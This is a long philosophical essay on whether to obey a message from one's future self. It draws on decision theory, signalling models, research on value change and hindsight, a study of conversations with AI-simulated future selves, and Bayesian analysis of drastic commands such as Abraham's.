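Expecting to be glad that you resigned isn't always a good reason to resign. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, agrees that such reasoning often works. When she was deciding whether to work on her paper or go to a film, she realized that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child can reason in the same way. She will love the child and be glad that it exists, and yet she should wait.

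Harman denies that the girl's later preference is unreasonable, or that love must have warped her judgement. A woman who had a child at fourteen can accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. Her love for that particular child makes the preference reasonable, but the girl who is still deciding doesn't love that child yet. So a preference can be reasonable later, rest on no misleading evidence, and still be one you shouldn't have now.

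This refutes what Harman calls Reflection for Desires, the principle that you should now prefer whatever you reasonably expect to prefer later, provided the later preference will be reasonable and you won't then be worse placed to judge facts or values. Her other main example is parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. Harman claims they should prefer the implant, and admits this is controversial. But to refute the principle, she needs only the weaker claim that they aren't required to prefer that the baby go without it.

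The girl will be glad whichever she does, because if she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. Harman thinks that having a child at fourteen is still a bad decision, so being glad either way doesn't make both choices reasonable. Picking the choice you will be *more* glad about can also lead you wrong. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely managing, and whose family would all be considerably worse off if she had a fifth child. She would be passionately glad of the fifth child if she had it, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't, because prudence stirs less passion than love.

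Harman still counts future gladness as evidence, since people are usually glad of a choice because it was good. The evidence fails if the gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It also fails if you would be glad because you were attached to someone or because you couldn't identify with the person you would otherwise have been. Her example of joining the army reserves shows the last problem. You now like your tendency to challenge authority and don't mind being lazy. The army would make you tough and respectful, and you would come to approve of both changes. In Harman's view, that approval isn't a good reason to enlist.

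For example, a later self who did resign may have retrained as a nurse and married someone it met on the course. It may tell you to resign because it can't bear to think of a life without that person, even if you would have been happier staying. The instruction is stronger evidence if it comes from a later self who stayed in the job, which could exist on a changeable timeline. That self will have made friends and formed habits at the firm that incline it to be glad it stayed, so if it still writes "Resign today", something has outweighed them. You can't tell from the order which of these lives the sender has led.

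### A life you can't imagine yet

All this assumes you can picture the life you are being told to choose. L. A. Paul argues that for some choices you can't. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on such choices, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have already done it. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, love their new lives, and urge you to join them, but they say a mere human can't understand what being a vampire is like.

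Paul sees a difficulty in relying on people who have become vampires, even if they are sincere, because they are no longer human and now have the preferences of vampires. She thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches you something you couldn't learn any other way and may also change what you care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes "personal" transformation, which changes your core preferences and life goals, from "epistemic" transformation, which teaches you what something is like.

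A letter from your later self removes most of the doubt you may have about whether what suited your friends would suit you. But your later self wrote it with preferences acquired by changing, and you can't learn from two words what the new life is like. Paul would have you ask whether you want to discover who you will become if you resign. This is useful advice if you are curious about a new career and can take the risk. It seems much less useful if you have children to feed, and a writer who burns her only manuscript to find out what that is like can't get it back.

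Harman (2015) is more optimistic in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. She argues that a woman who can't imagine being a mother can still decide rationally whether to become one, by relying on what other people tell her about the value of motherhood. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses, because they may be glad that their children exist and wrongly take this as evidence that they chose well. Your later self could be making the same mistake when it tells you "Resign today".

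Sometimes you want your values to change. Agnes Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* discusses people who set out to appreciate classical music before they can hear much in it. Such a person knows that her appreciation is incomplete and wants to improve it. Callard calls her reason for going to concerts "proleptic", or anticipatory, because it depends on a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. On Callard's account, learning to value something new can't be reduced to satisfying the values she already has. We may not need a new kind of reason here, because "I want to become someone who loves this music" already sounds like an ordinary desire. Either way, she has a good reason to take the advice of a later self who loves Bruckner.

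If you have been trying for years to care less about money and status, you can treat "Resign today" in the same way, as advice from someone who has succeeded. You have no such reason to obey if you have never felt that anything was wrong with how you value your job. The word "today" also fits poorly with Callard's account of how people change. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason writes that the moment when someone says "let's go for it" is part of a much longer process, and that a single decision doesn't transform anybody. You might expect a later self who wanted to help you change to write "Take up painting" well before "Resign".

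### Giving each self a share

Pettigrew thinks you should value each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that your past, present and future selves assign to it, but use only your present credences. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are all these selves. Your present self is the chief executive for the moment, and has to decide on behalf of the whole.

One of his examples is Aneri, who has to choose between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, but still enough that police work would frustrate her as she is now. She also knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, so if she joins the police she will probably come to like the life. Suppose she now rates the police at 2 and conservation at 6. If she chooses conservation, her rating will stay at 6, but if she joins the police,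 she will come to rate police work at 18. With a weight of *w* on that future self, and the rest on selves who share her present view, joining the police is worth

(1 − w) × 2 + w × 18 = 2 + 16w

This exceeds 6 if *w* is more than 1/4. The same figures would also apply to someone who dislikes the idea of resigning but expects to love the life that follows.

Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to selves who are less closely connected to you, whether because they live far in the future or because their values are far from yours. If the weight were fixed, a future self could prevail by having extreme enough values. With a fixed weight of 0.2, a future self who rated police work at 18 wouldn't persuade Aneri to join, since the total would be 5.2, but one who rated it at 50 would, with a total of 11.6. If the weight shrinks as values diverge, a more extreme self may get no more influence than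 a moderate one. Pettigrew uses this to explain why Fernando should bind himself to give to charity, no matter how strongly he will later object.

Pettigrew leaves a lot of room for judgement. His later summary for Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), says that you must give your future selves some weight, because your decisions affect them, but that you may be allowed to give your present self a bit more. It adds that you may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for you. The averaging also requires a common scale for the strength of your desires at different times. Arntzenius notes that some people think it makes no sense to ask whether you want something as strongly today as you will next year. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of making the comparison.

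Even with a common scale, "Resign today" shows only that a later self, with the values it has when it writes, ranks resigning above staying. Pettigrew thinks you should instead compare how much you would value having resigned if you resigned with how much you would value having stayed if you stayed. This comparison can favor a different option from the later self's ranking, as he shows with two imaginary pills. Pill A makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes you hate both, the chocolate slightly less. You can have pill A followed by the sorbet, or pill B followed by the chocolate. Whichever you choose, you will prefer chocolate to sorbet, but you should obviously take pill A and eat a dessert you love. A later self who wrote back "Have the chocolate" would be reporting its tastes accurately, but if you obeyed, you would take pill B and eat a dessert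 you hate.

For the same reason, Pettigrew rejects "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning altogether, while Harman accepts it as fallible evidence. Harman seems closer to the truth about ordinary choices, where your values won't change much and you tend to be glad because things went well. But Pettigrew is right that for a choice that would change your values, you would need to know how strongly the sender feels about its life, and you can't learn that from a two-word instruction.

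### Growth or corruption?

Most people would welcome some changes in their values, such as becoming more patient, and dread others, such as becoming cruel. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about fun, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail would help. The Russian regards his own expected change as corruption. If you could tell growth from corruption, you could listen to later selves who had grown and ignore those who had been corrupted.

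If you draw the line by asking which changes you approve of today, you will always favor your present values. The young Russian's word "corrupted" does this, and a racist who expected to become more tolerant could use the same word. If you ask your later self instead, you have the opposite problem of always favoring your later values. Pettigrew discusses this problem in connection with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steers judge it legitimate. He considers a worry, raised by Cass Sunstein and Paul, that when a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. Harman's proviso that your later self be no worse placed to judge values has a similar weakness, since the Russian's two selves would each claim to be better placed.

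A more promising approach is to ask how the new values came about rather than what they are. Drugs and brainwashing are suspect whatever they make you value. But values can't be corrupt just because your surroundings shaped them. By that standard both of the Russian's selves could be corrupt, since he may have absorbed his socialism from other students and his later opinions from other landowners. With Ulysses, you can say that the song would make him want his freedom whether or not the rocks were deadly. To apply that test to the Russian, you would have to ask whether owning land would have turned him against the gift whether or not the gift was good, and his two selves disagree partly about what makes a gift good.

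Still, people with different values often agree about bad ways to change one's mind. Both Russians may accept that fear, flattery and self-interest distort judgement, and that listening to people who will have to live with a decision improves it. Suppose the older man spent twenty years talking with peasants, who convinced him that they would rather have schools than land. The younger man should take that seriously, even though he dislikes the conclusion. But if the older man began to have doubts in the week he saw the estate's accounts, his change of mind fails a test that he himself accepts. The test can distinguish these cases without assuming that either set of values is correct.

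This test doesn't cover every case. Someone who joins a religious order may think that obedience and prayer improved her judgement, while her earlier self regards them as ways of wearing a person down. The two share no standard for settling this, so any answer takes a side. Even where the test works, you need to know how the sender changed, which an unexplained order leaves out. The best substitute is what you know now about where your life is heading. For example, if you are about to inherit an estate, you have a specific reason to distrust a later self who tells you to keep it.

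### How much can a biased sender tell you?

Suppose you can't tell whether your later self has grown or been corrupted, but you know roughly how far its wishes differ from yours. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of communication between an informed sender and a receiver with slightly different aims. They meant it for two separate parties, but this report extends it by treating your later self as the sender.

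In this example, you can cut back your work by any amount from 0 (carrying on as now) to 1 (resigning). The best amount by your present values depends on facts that only your later self knows, and you consider every amount equally likely to be best. Your loss is the square of the distance between the amount you choose and the best amount. Your later self wants you to cut back by *b* more than the best amount, and its loss is the square of the distance between your choice and its own target. It can send you any message without adding to its loss, and you can't check whether the message is true.

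If *b* is 0, as with Arntzenius's friend, the sender has no reason to mislead you and can tell you the number. If *b* is 0.05 and you believed whatever number the sender gave, it would add 0.05 to the truth. You would expect this and subtract 0.05, so it would add more, and exact figures would stop being credible. Vague messages can still be credible, because exaggerating would mean switching to the next message up, which would get the sender more than it wanted. At a bias of 0.05, the most informative arrangement that neither side would want to abandon has three messages.

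| The best amount is between | You respond by cutting back by |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

You respond to each message with the middle of its range. At each cut-off, the sender is equally happy to send either of the two neighbouring messages. If the best amount is 0.133, for example, the sender wants 0.183, which is halfway between your responses of 0.067 and 0.3. This condition makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.2 here. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1 if their widths are about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Four don't fit, because their total width would be more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. Even two ranges need a total width of more than 4*b*, so if *b* is 0.25 or more, the sender can't say anything credible.

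If "Resign today" is the strongest of the three messages, you should cut back by about three quarters, because a sender who leans towards less work would send it whenever the best cut is above 0.47. A message to carry on as you are would be much more precise, since it would place the best cut below 0.13. So if you know which way your values are likely to drift, you learn more from an order that goes against the drift. The middle-aged Russian, for example, would tell his younger self far more by writing "Give the land away."

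A sender that has lost its credibility may still be worth obeying. With three messages and a bias of 0.05, your average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if you hear nothing. If you could bind yourself in advance to do exactly what the sender asked, it would have no reason to exaggerate, and your loss would be only *b*², or 0.0025. Binding yourself is better than hearing nothing until the bias reaches about 0.29. At a bias of 0.25, for example, you would lose 0.0625. But once you had the letter, you would always be tempted to do a little less than the sender asked.

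The limit of 0.25 also depends on your being able to cut back by any amount. Suppose you can only resign or stay, and resigning is better by your values when the best amount is above 0.5. A later self with a bias of 0.25 would order you to resign whenever that amount was above 0.25. A third of its orders would be mistakes by your values, but those mistakes would do relatively little harm, and on average you would do better to obey. If you were strongly inclined to stay beforehand, as in the earlier job example, the later self would have to be less biased for obeying to make sense.

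Crawford and Sobel assume that both sides know the bias, *b*, which seriously limits how well their model applies to a message from your own future. You may not know the size of the bias, or even its direction. A depressed later self might want you to do less of everything, while one that had run out of money might want you to work harder. Without knowing *b*, you can't tell how much to allow for exaggeration.

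The other limit is that you will become the sender. An ordinary receiver has no reason to care whether a biased adviser gets what it wants, but if Pettigrew is right, you have to give your later self's wishes some weight. With a weight of *w*, your target moves towards the sender's, and the gap between you shrinks from *b* to (1 − *w*) × *b*. At a weight of 1/4, a bias of 0.3 becomes 0.225, which is small enough for two credible messages. Your choice may also change the bias, since you could come to want different things if you resign than if you stay. And because your later self remembers being you, it may not want to manipulate you and may just write what it thinks. You would then only need to subtract the bias, if you knew how far people's values usually move over that many years.

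## Do people in fact change, and do they judge better later?

Psychologists have measured how much people's values change and how much people expect them to change. The expectations matter because you can only guess how much your future self still resembles you.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them women who had visited the website of a French television show about happiness. In one part, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security. Some then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, and so on for other ages, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life.

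People predicted that they would change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. The standardized gap between predictions and memories was 0.46 for values, 0.19 for preferences such as favourite music, and 0.14 for personality. The gap for values shrank with age but was still 0.34 among the oldest participants. In a smaller study, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 for a concert this week by their favourite band from ten years ago.

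If these results are right, you probably overestimate how much a distant sender shares your values. But Jarrett (2013) complains in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the researchers never followed anyone for ten years, so the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and his co-authors anticipated this objection and looked at an American survey that gave 3,808 adults a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The two sets of scores agreed at 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. In the French sample, remembered and current personality agreed at 0.51, and predicted and current personality at 0.65. This suggests that the memories were about right and that people predicted too little change. However, the two surveys used different tests, and there was no such check for values.

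Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose you think each of your five favourite things has a 30% chance of changing. Your best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so you predict no changes. But the expected number of changes is 1.5, and if the five are independent, there is an 83% chance of at least one. So you could be perfectly calibrated and still appear to have the illusion.

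Another of the studies avoids most of this problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking how. They still predicted less change than older people reported. Jarrett thinks this doesn't entirely solve the problem, but the study is the best evidence that the illusion is more than a statistical artefact.

Even so, expecting little change can be reasonable. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but expected no further increase. This roughly matches how people change on average. Chicago Booth describes research by Oleg Urminsky and his colleagues, who found that people do expect to change, but mostly for the better. Someone who expects to improve may be too quick to assume that an unwelcome order from their future self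 reflects greater wisdom.

The letter itself may also make your later self seem more like you than it is. Christensen, Hershfield and Maglio found in *Back to the Present* that people judge their present and future selves more similar when they start from the future and think back to the present. The letter prompts you to think in that direction, but it doesn't make your values any more alike.

### How far do values move?

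The newest long study of adults suggests that average values change slowly. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed ratings by 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. The importance of universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year. Achievement and stimulation each fell by 0.015. Over ten years, that is about a fifth of a standard deviation for universalism and less for the other two.

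Averages can hide large individual changes that cancel out. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that about half the variation in the ratings was within individuals rather than between them, but that half includes measurement error and passing moods. Steady personal trends accounted for only about 1 to 2% of the variation.

Correlations give a better idea of individual change. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to other people, and 0 that their earlier place didn't help predict their later one. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite average correlations of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Few people change their values much in six weeks, so the six-week correlation is probably below 1 mostly because of noise. Dividing the second figure by the first roughly corrects for this and gives 0.56 / 0.75 ≈ 0.75 for one to two years.

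Some values are less stable than that. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) cites an Australian study in which the uncorrected two-year correlation was 0.58 for self-direction but only 0.26 for power. If you stay in your job mainly because you enjoy being in charge, you have less reason to be confident that your later self will still care about that.

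Their own study followed two German samples for 18 and 26 years, and found that all the values they measured changed up to the age of 40. As people aged, they came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. An instruction to resign today fits this pattern, so it is weaker evidence than an order to stay and work harder would be. But the Dutch study found a somewhat different pattern, in which older people came to give slightly less weight to conformity and benevolence.

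Much less is known about how values change over a lifetime. Personality may stand in for them, since *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that some moral values were nearly as stable as personality traits over three years. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) found an average correlation of 0.31 between people's scores on the same personality trait fifty years apart, after correcting for measurement error. A teenager who hears from their future self in their sixties should therefore expect some resemblance, but not much.

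### What does hindsight add?

Your later self knows how some things turned out, and knowing that a firm collapsed, for example, takes no special wisdom. But people who know an outcome tend to misjudge how predictable it was.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas, with four possible endings. People he told that a particular ending had happened rated it as more likely than people he told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. In a study he ran with Ruth Beyth the same year, students predicted what would happen on President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When they later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

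This hindsight bias matters less when you want to know whether the firm will fail than when you want to know whether you could have seen it coming. A later self that overrates its old foresight can still be right about the failure. But if it thinks it "knew all along", it may leave out the reason because it assumes you already half know it. It may also draw too strong a lesson from one result. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people thought better of a medical decision when it turned out well, even though the doctor had known the same things in either case. A later self that took a sensible risk and lost may likewise tell you to avoid sensible risks.

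### The path not taken

The larger problem is that your later self has lived only one life. If it stayed in the job, it knows how staying turned out but can only imagine having resigned. To see how much this matters, suppose you are equally unsure how good each path would be, with a standard deviation of 10 points for each, and that neither tells you anything about the other. Your uncertainty about the difference between them has a standard deviation of

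√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14

Once you have lived through one path, your uncertainty about which path was better falls to 10. So ten years of experience remove less than a third of it, though you may feel they have settled the question.

Memory can also favour the option you chose. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products and then choose one of two to keep. Afterwards they rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. But in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this could happen even if choosing didn't change the women's preferences. The first ratings are imprecise, and the choice reveals which product the person preferred, so we should expect the second ratings to shift in favour of that product.

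Studies of memory are more convincing. In 2000, Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson had people choose between options that each had good and bad features. When people tried to remember which features belonged to which option, their mistakes tended to favour the one they had chosen. Linda Henkel and Mather later misled some people about which option they had picked. These people's memories favoured the option they *believed* they had chosen, which their real preferences can't explain.

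Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1995 that people regret their actions more in the short run but their failures to act more in the long run. Part of their explanation is that an action has definite consequences, while people can imagine unlimited benefits from something they never did. Someone who stayed in a job for thirty years, for example, can imagine a second career in which nothing went wrong.

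Both of these tendencies may lead a later self to send the instruction "Resign today". A later self that resigned may remember the choice as better than it was, and one that stayed may regret never having tried. Regret is less likely to produce an instruction to burn the manuscript, because a writer who kept it has less reason to daydream about having burned it.

For *If I Knew Then What I Know Now* (2019), Robin Kowalski and Annie McCord asked Americans aged at least 30 what advice they would give their younger selves. The most common subjects were relationships, education and selfhood. Participants thought that following the advice would do more to bring them closer to the person they wanted to be than to the person they felt they ought to be. But the study couldn't show that the advice was good, because someone who left university and now advises staying, for example, can only guess what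 finishing the degree would have been like.

### Talking to a simulated future self

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when a future self speaks to them. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each undecided between two options, such as going to graduate school or getting a job. A control group thought the decision over as usual. The others talked for at least seven minutes with AI-generated versions of themselves, thirty years older, with aged faces and cloned voices. Two groups met a single future self, who had taken either option A or option B. A third group met both. A fourth met both, plus one who had taken an option C that the system had invented.

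The main measure was which option people said they preferred before and after.

| Group | People who moved | Control group | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met A only | 18.4% to A | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| Met B only | 15.4% to B | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| Met A and B | 34.2% to either | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| Met A, B and C | 20.0% to C | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The abstract describes the effect of meeting a single future self as significant, but neither result reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. The first compares about seven people out of 38 with three out of 37. On those counts alone, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the published figure must come from a different comparison. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of the control group that moved to B, 5.3% and 2.7%. The result for option C is stronger, but it compares eight people with one, and the control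 group had never heard of option C.

It isn't quite clear whether the simulations gave advice. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self* says the researchers deliberately kept them from making suggestions, but the paper describes the single versions as "advocating" for an option and says participants could ask about regrets and advice. The researchers also had the system write futures in which each choice turned out well. No participant received a bare order like "Resign today".

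A language model wrote each simulated self's memories from the participant's own answers, so they were not evidence of what would really happen. When two such selves both report happy lives, they give you little reason to prefer one option. Yet over a third of the people who met both changed their minds. Thinking about the options in more detail may have helped them, but the result could equally mean that a familiar face persuades people whether or not evidence supports what it says.

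The experiment measured only what people said they would choose, immediately afterwards. Those who had switched also tended to report weaker intentions to follow through. All groups, including the control, felt more connected to their future selves by the end, and the conversations did not increase this feeling significantly more than ordinary reflection did.

### Where should you start?

The correlations suggest starting probabilities for how often people's values change. Suppose that how much people care about their careers follows a bell curve. If the correlation is 0.75, a randomly chosen person has a 23% chance of being on the other side of the average one to two years later. For someone who starts one standard deviation above the average, the chance is 13%. With the fifty-year correlation of 0.31 for personality, the chance for a randomly chosen person rises to 40%, not far below the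 50% you would expect from a stranger.

Hindsight research doesn't supply an error rate for orders like "Resign today", so any figure is a judgement. Biased memory and long-term regret both make 5% look optimistic, so the table below uses 20%. It otherwise keeps the earlier figures for resigning and assumes, pessimistically, that a later self who has crossed the average would tell you to resign whatever the facts.

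| Recipient and sender | Chance that the sender has crossed the average | Value of obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Adult who cares strongly about work, sender one to two years ahead | 13% | 10 |
| Typical adult, sender one to two years ahead | 23% | 5 |
| Sixteen-year-old, sender fifty years ahead | 40% | 0 |
| A stranger's values | 50% | −2 |

A typical adult who hears from a self a year or two ahead can therefore start with a modest presumption that obeying is worthwhile, if the sender is well and resigning would be no worse than the example assumes. A teenager can't presume this about a message from their elderly self. If you expect an upheaval before the sender writes, you also have reason to think your values are more likely to change. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists marriage, parenthood, retirement, war and economic crisis among the possible causes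 of change in adults.

None of this evidence comes close to what the writer would need before burning her manuscript. Even for the adult with strong and stable values, the table gives about a one in eight chance of change, and she needed it to be below one in 550. She would have to know something about her later self that she couldn't learn from studies of other people.

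## Does a drastic instruction undermine trust in its sender?

The writer can learn something about her later self from the order itself, because some senders are much more likely than others to tell someone to burn a book. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case in Genesis, where God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac and gives no reason. Abraham ties Isaac to an altar and takes out his knife before an angel stops him.

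### What Kant and Kierkegaard hold fixed

Immanuel Kant thought Abraham should have refused to kill his son. *Three Perspectives on Abraham’s Defense against Kant’s Charge of Immoral Conduct* (Palmquist and Rudisill, 2009) quotes the reply Kant wrote for him in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). It begins, "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain." Abraham then says he isn't certain the voice is God's, and never can be, even if it comes from the visible heaven.

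Kant says "never" because we know the world through our senses, which show us only finite things. Palmquist and Rudisill compare this to standing between two railway lines, one a thousand miles long and the other endless. The lines look the same from where you stand, just as a hallucination or a demon might seem the same as God. But Kant thinks anyone can know by reason that killing an innocent person is wrong, so a voice that commands it can't be God's, however majestic it sounds.

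Nica (2017), in *Modern Perspectives on Faith*, separates the claim about the voice from the claim about the killing, and points out that the second does not depend on the first. As Nica reads Kant, Abraham should have followed his conscience even if he had been sure that God was speaking. This reading makes Kant relevant to the writer, who is sure of her letter's sender.

In *Fear and Trembling*, Kierkegaard contrasts Abraham, who obeys God's command to sacrifice Isaac, with Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the becalmed Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon gives up one duty for a wider one, and all of Greece can understand why. Abraham sets aside his duty to Isaac because God has asked him to, not to save a people. Kierkegaard calls this a "teleological suspension of the ethical", in which a higher purpose puts ordinary morality on hold. Abraham can't justify himself to anyone,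 because any justification would appeal to the morality he has set aside. For Kierkegaard he is "either a murderer or a believer", and nothing obvious could save him if he had misunderstood God.

Kierkegaard's Abraham doesn't expect to lose his son. He is ready to kill Isaac if God insists, but believes to the last that God won't. Kierkegaard denies that Abraham reached this belief by calculation, but Palmquist and Rudisill think Abraham had good evidence for it. God had promised him a great nation of descendants through Isaac, who had no children yet. Abraham had also pleaded with God to spare Sodom, yet he didn't plead for Isaac, and he told his servants that he and Isaac would both come back. The writer has no such promise, and nobody will step in to stop her.

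Kant rejects the belief that God is speaking because the killing would be wrong, whereas Kierkegaard's Abraham trusts the command and the promise and sets morality aside. Philosophers still disagree about which response is right. Robert Adams proposed that if a supposedly divine command seems abhorrently evil, we should infer that God didn't give it. Rissler (2002), in *A psychological constraint on obedience to God's commands*, questions that rule in light of Adams's own view that God is the standard of goodness. Quinn (2002), in *Obligation, divine commands and Abraham's dilemma*, argues that Adams hasn't shown his answer to be better than Kierkegaard's, which is that the command is real and Abraham does no wrong by obeying it.

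### From 99% to 17%

The writer can't use Adams's solution, because she already knows who sent the order and her later self, unlike Kant's God, isn't good by definition. But she can still ask how likely a sound later self would be to write "Burn your only manuscript tonight." Kant holds that a perfectly good God would never order Isaac's death, whereas there is a small chance that a sound later self would order a book burned.

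*Predicting Divine Action* (Burling 2018) sets out a formal procedure for working out how likely God is to do something, based on our moral knowledge and the idea of a perfect being. The writer's task is easier because a sound later self shares her values. She can think of the circumstances in which she would want the book burned and estimate how often they would arise.

Suppose she starts out 99% confident that her later self is sound. She thinks a sound sender would give this order once in 10,000 messages, and an unsound one once in 20. These figures are invented, but Bayes's rule, the formula she needs in order to conditionalize, shows what follows from them. Her credence that the sender is sound should now be

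(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.000099 / 0.000599 ≈ 0.17

You can check this by counting. Out of a million messages, 990,000 would come from sound senders, who would give the order 99 times. The other 10,000 would come from unsound senders, who would give it 500 times. So only 99 of the 599 orders, about one in six, would come from sound senders, even though they send nearly all the messages.

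Being certain of the sender's identity doesn't prevent this, because she already knew the sender was herself when she set her confidence at 99%. Any doubt must therefore be about the sender's freedom, health or values. The next table divides the 1% of unsound senders into these three groups, again with invented figures.

| The sender is | Chance beforehand | Gives this order once in | Chance afterwards |
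|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 99% | 10,000 messages | 17% |
| coerced | 0.1% | 5 messages | 33% |
| impaired | 0.4% | 20 messages | 33% |
| changed in values | 0.5% | 50 messages | 17% |

Coercion was the least likely of the four beforehand, at one in a thousand, but it is now twice as likely as soundness. If the writer can think of someone who would want the book destroyed, she should take coercion seriously.

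Armed forces face a similar problem. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, President Nixon was seriously depressed about Watergate at the time. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) says Hering's question has no good answer. A code can show that the president gave an order, but not that he was well when he gave it. If an unwell president is more likely to order a launch, the order itself is a reason to doubt him.

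### What if the stakes are enormous?

Kant warned that evil can disguise itself as good, but Nica thinks he overlooked that good can also look like evil. Similarly, an order that looks insane may come from a sound sender who knows about something terrible. A sound later self remembers what the book meant to you, so they would tell you to burn it only if keeping it would be worse.

Let G be the average gain from burning the book when the sender is sound, and L the average loss when it isn't. The odds are 99 to 500 that the sender is sound, so obeying pays if

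99 × G > 500 × L

So G has to be more than about five times L. In the earlier manuscript example, the loss was 500 and the gain was 100, so the writer should keep her book. She should burn it only if the gain would be above about 2,525.

An order from a sound sender doesn't show that the gain, G, is that large, because G is the harm avoided minus the value of the book. If the book is worth 500 to the writer and keeping it would do 600 of harm, a sound sender would tell her to burn it, but she would gain only 100. For the gain to reach 2,525, the harm would have to be about 3,025, or about six times the value of the book.

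But G is an average, and a rare disaster can make it very large. Suppose that nine out of ten such orders from sound senders would gain her 100, and the tenth would gain her 30,000 by preventing a disaster. The average is then 3,090, so she should burn the book. A history of a village cricket club could hardly cause a disaster on that scale, but a memoir could if it identified people hiding from a violent government.

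The answer also depends heavily on the other figures.

| Sound beforehand | Sound sender gives the order once in | Unsound sender gives it once in | Sound afterwards | Obey if G is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 20 | 17% | 5 × L |
| 90% | 10,000 | 20 | 2% | 56 × L |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 20 | 67% | 0.5 × L |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 20 | 95% | 0.05 × L |
| 99% | 1,000 | 20 | 66% | 0.5 × L |
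| 99% | 100,000 | 20 | 2% | 51 × L |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% | 0.1 × L |

If the gain and the loss are equal and you start out 99% confident that the sender is sound, you should obey only if an unsound sender is less than 99 times as likely as a sound one to give the order. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is 999 times. Few people could say whether they trust their later self 99% or 99.9%, but the decision can depend on the difference.

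A long record of good advice could justify starting near the top of the range. You might defend Abraham this way, since he had dealt with God for many years before hearing this command, unlike a father who hears such a voice for the first time today. But your later self's record is worth less, because people can stop being sound, and someone who has sent a hundred sensible letters could still be drunk when writing the next one.

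### Can you wait, or burn only the original?

The loss of 500 already reflects that the writer can't get her book back. But irreversibility gives her a separate reason to hesitate. If she keeps the book tonight, she can still burn it tomorrow, when she may know more.

Suppose the gain is 3,000 when the sender is sound. Burning the book tonight is worth about 0.165 × 3,000 − 0.835 × 500 ≈ 78, so if she had to choose now, obeying would be slightly better. But suppose she could find out by tomorrow whether the sender was sound. She would then burn the book only if it was, and waiting would be worth about 496 × u, where u is the chance that burning it tomorrow would still do the same good. This is more than 78 as long as u is above 0.16, so she should wait even if there is a five-in-six chance that tomorrow will be too late.

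This depends on her learning something in the meantime. If she would know no more tomorrow than she does tonight, waiting can't help her and may hurt her. Keeping the memoir can also be irreversible, since burning it won't protect anyone once the government has it.

The word "tonight" is evidence of urgency only if a sound sender would be more likely to include it than a coerced one. A sound sender might include it because she thought the matter urgent, but someone forcing the later self to write would also want the recipient to act before she could check.

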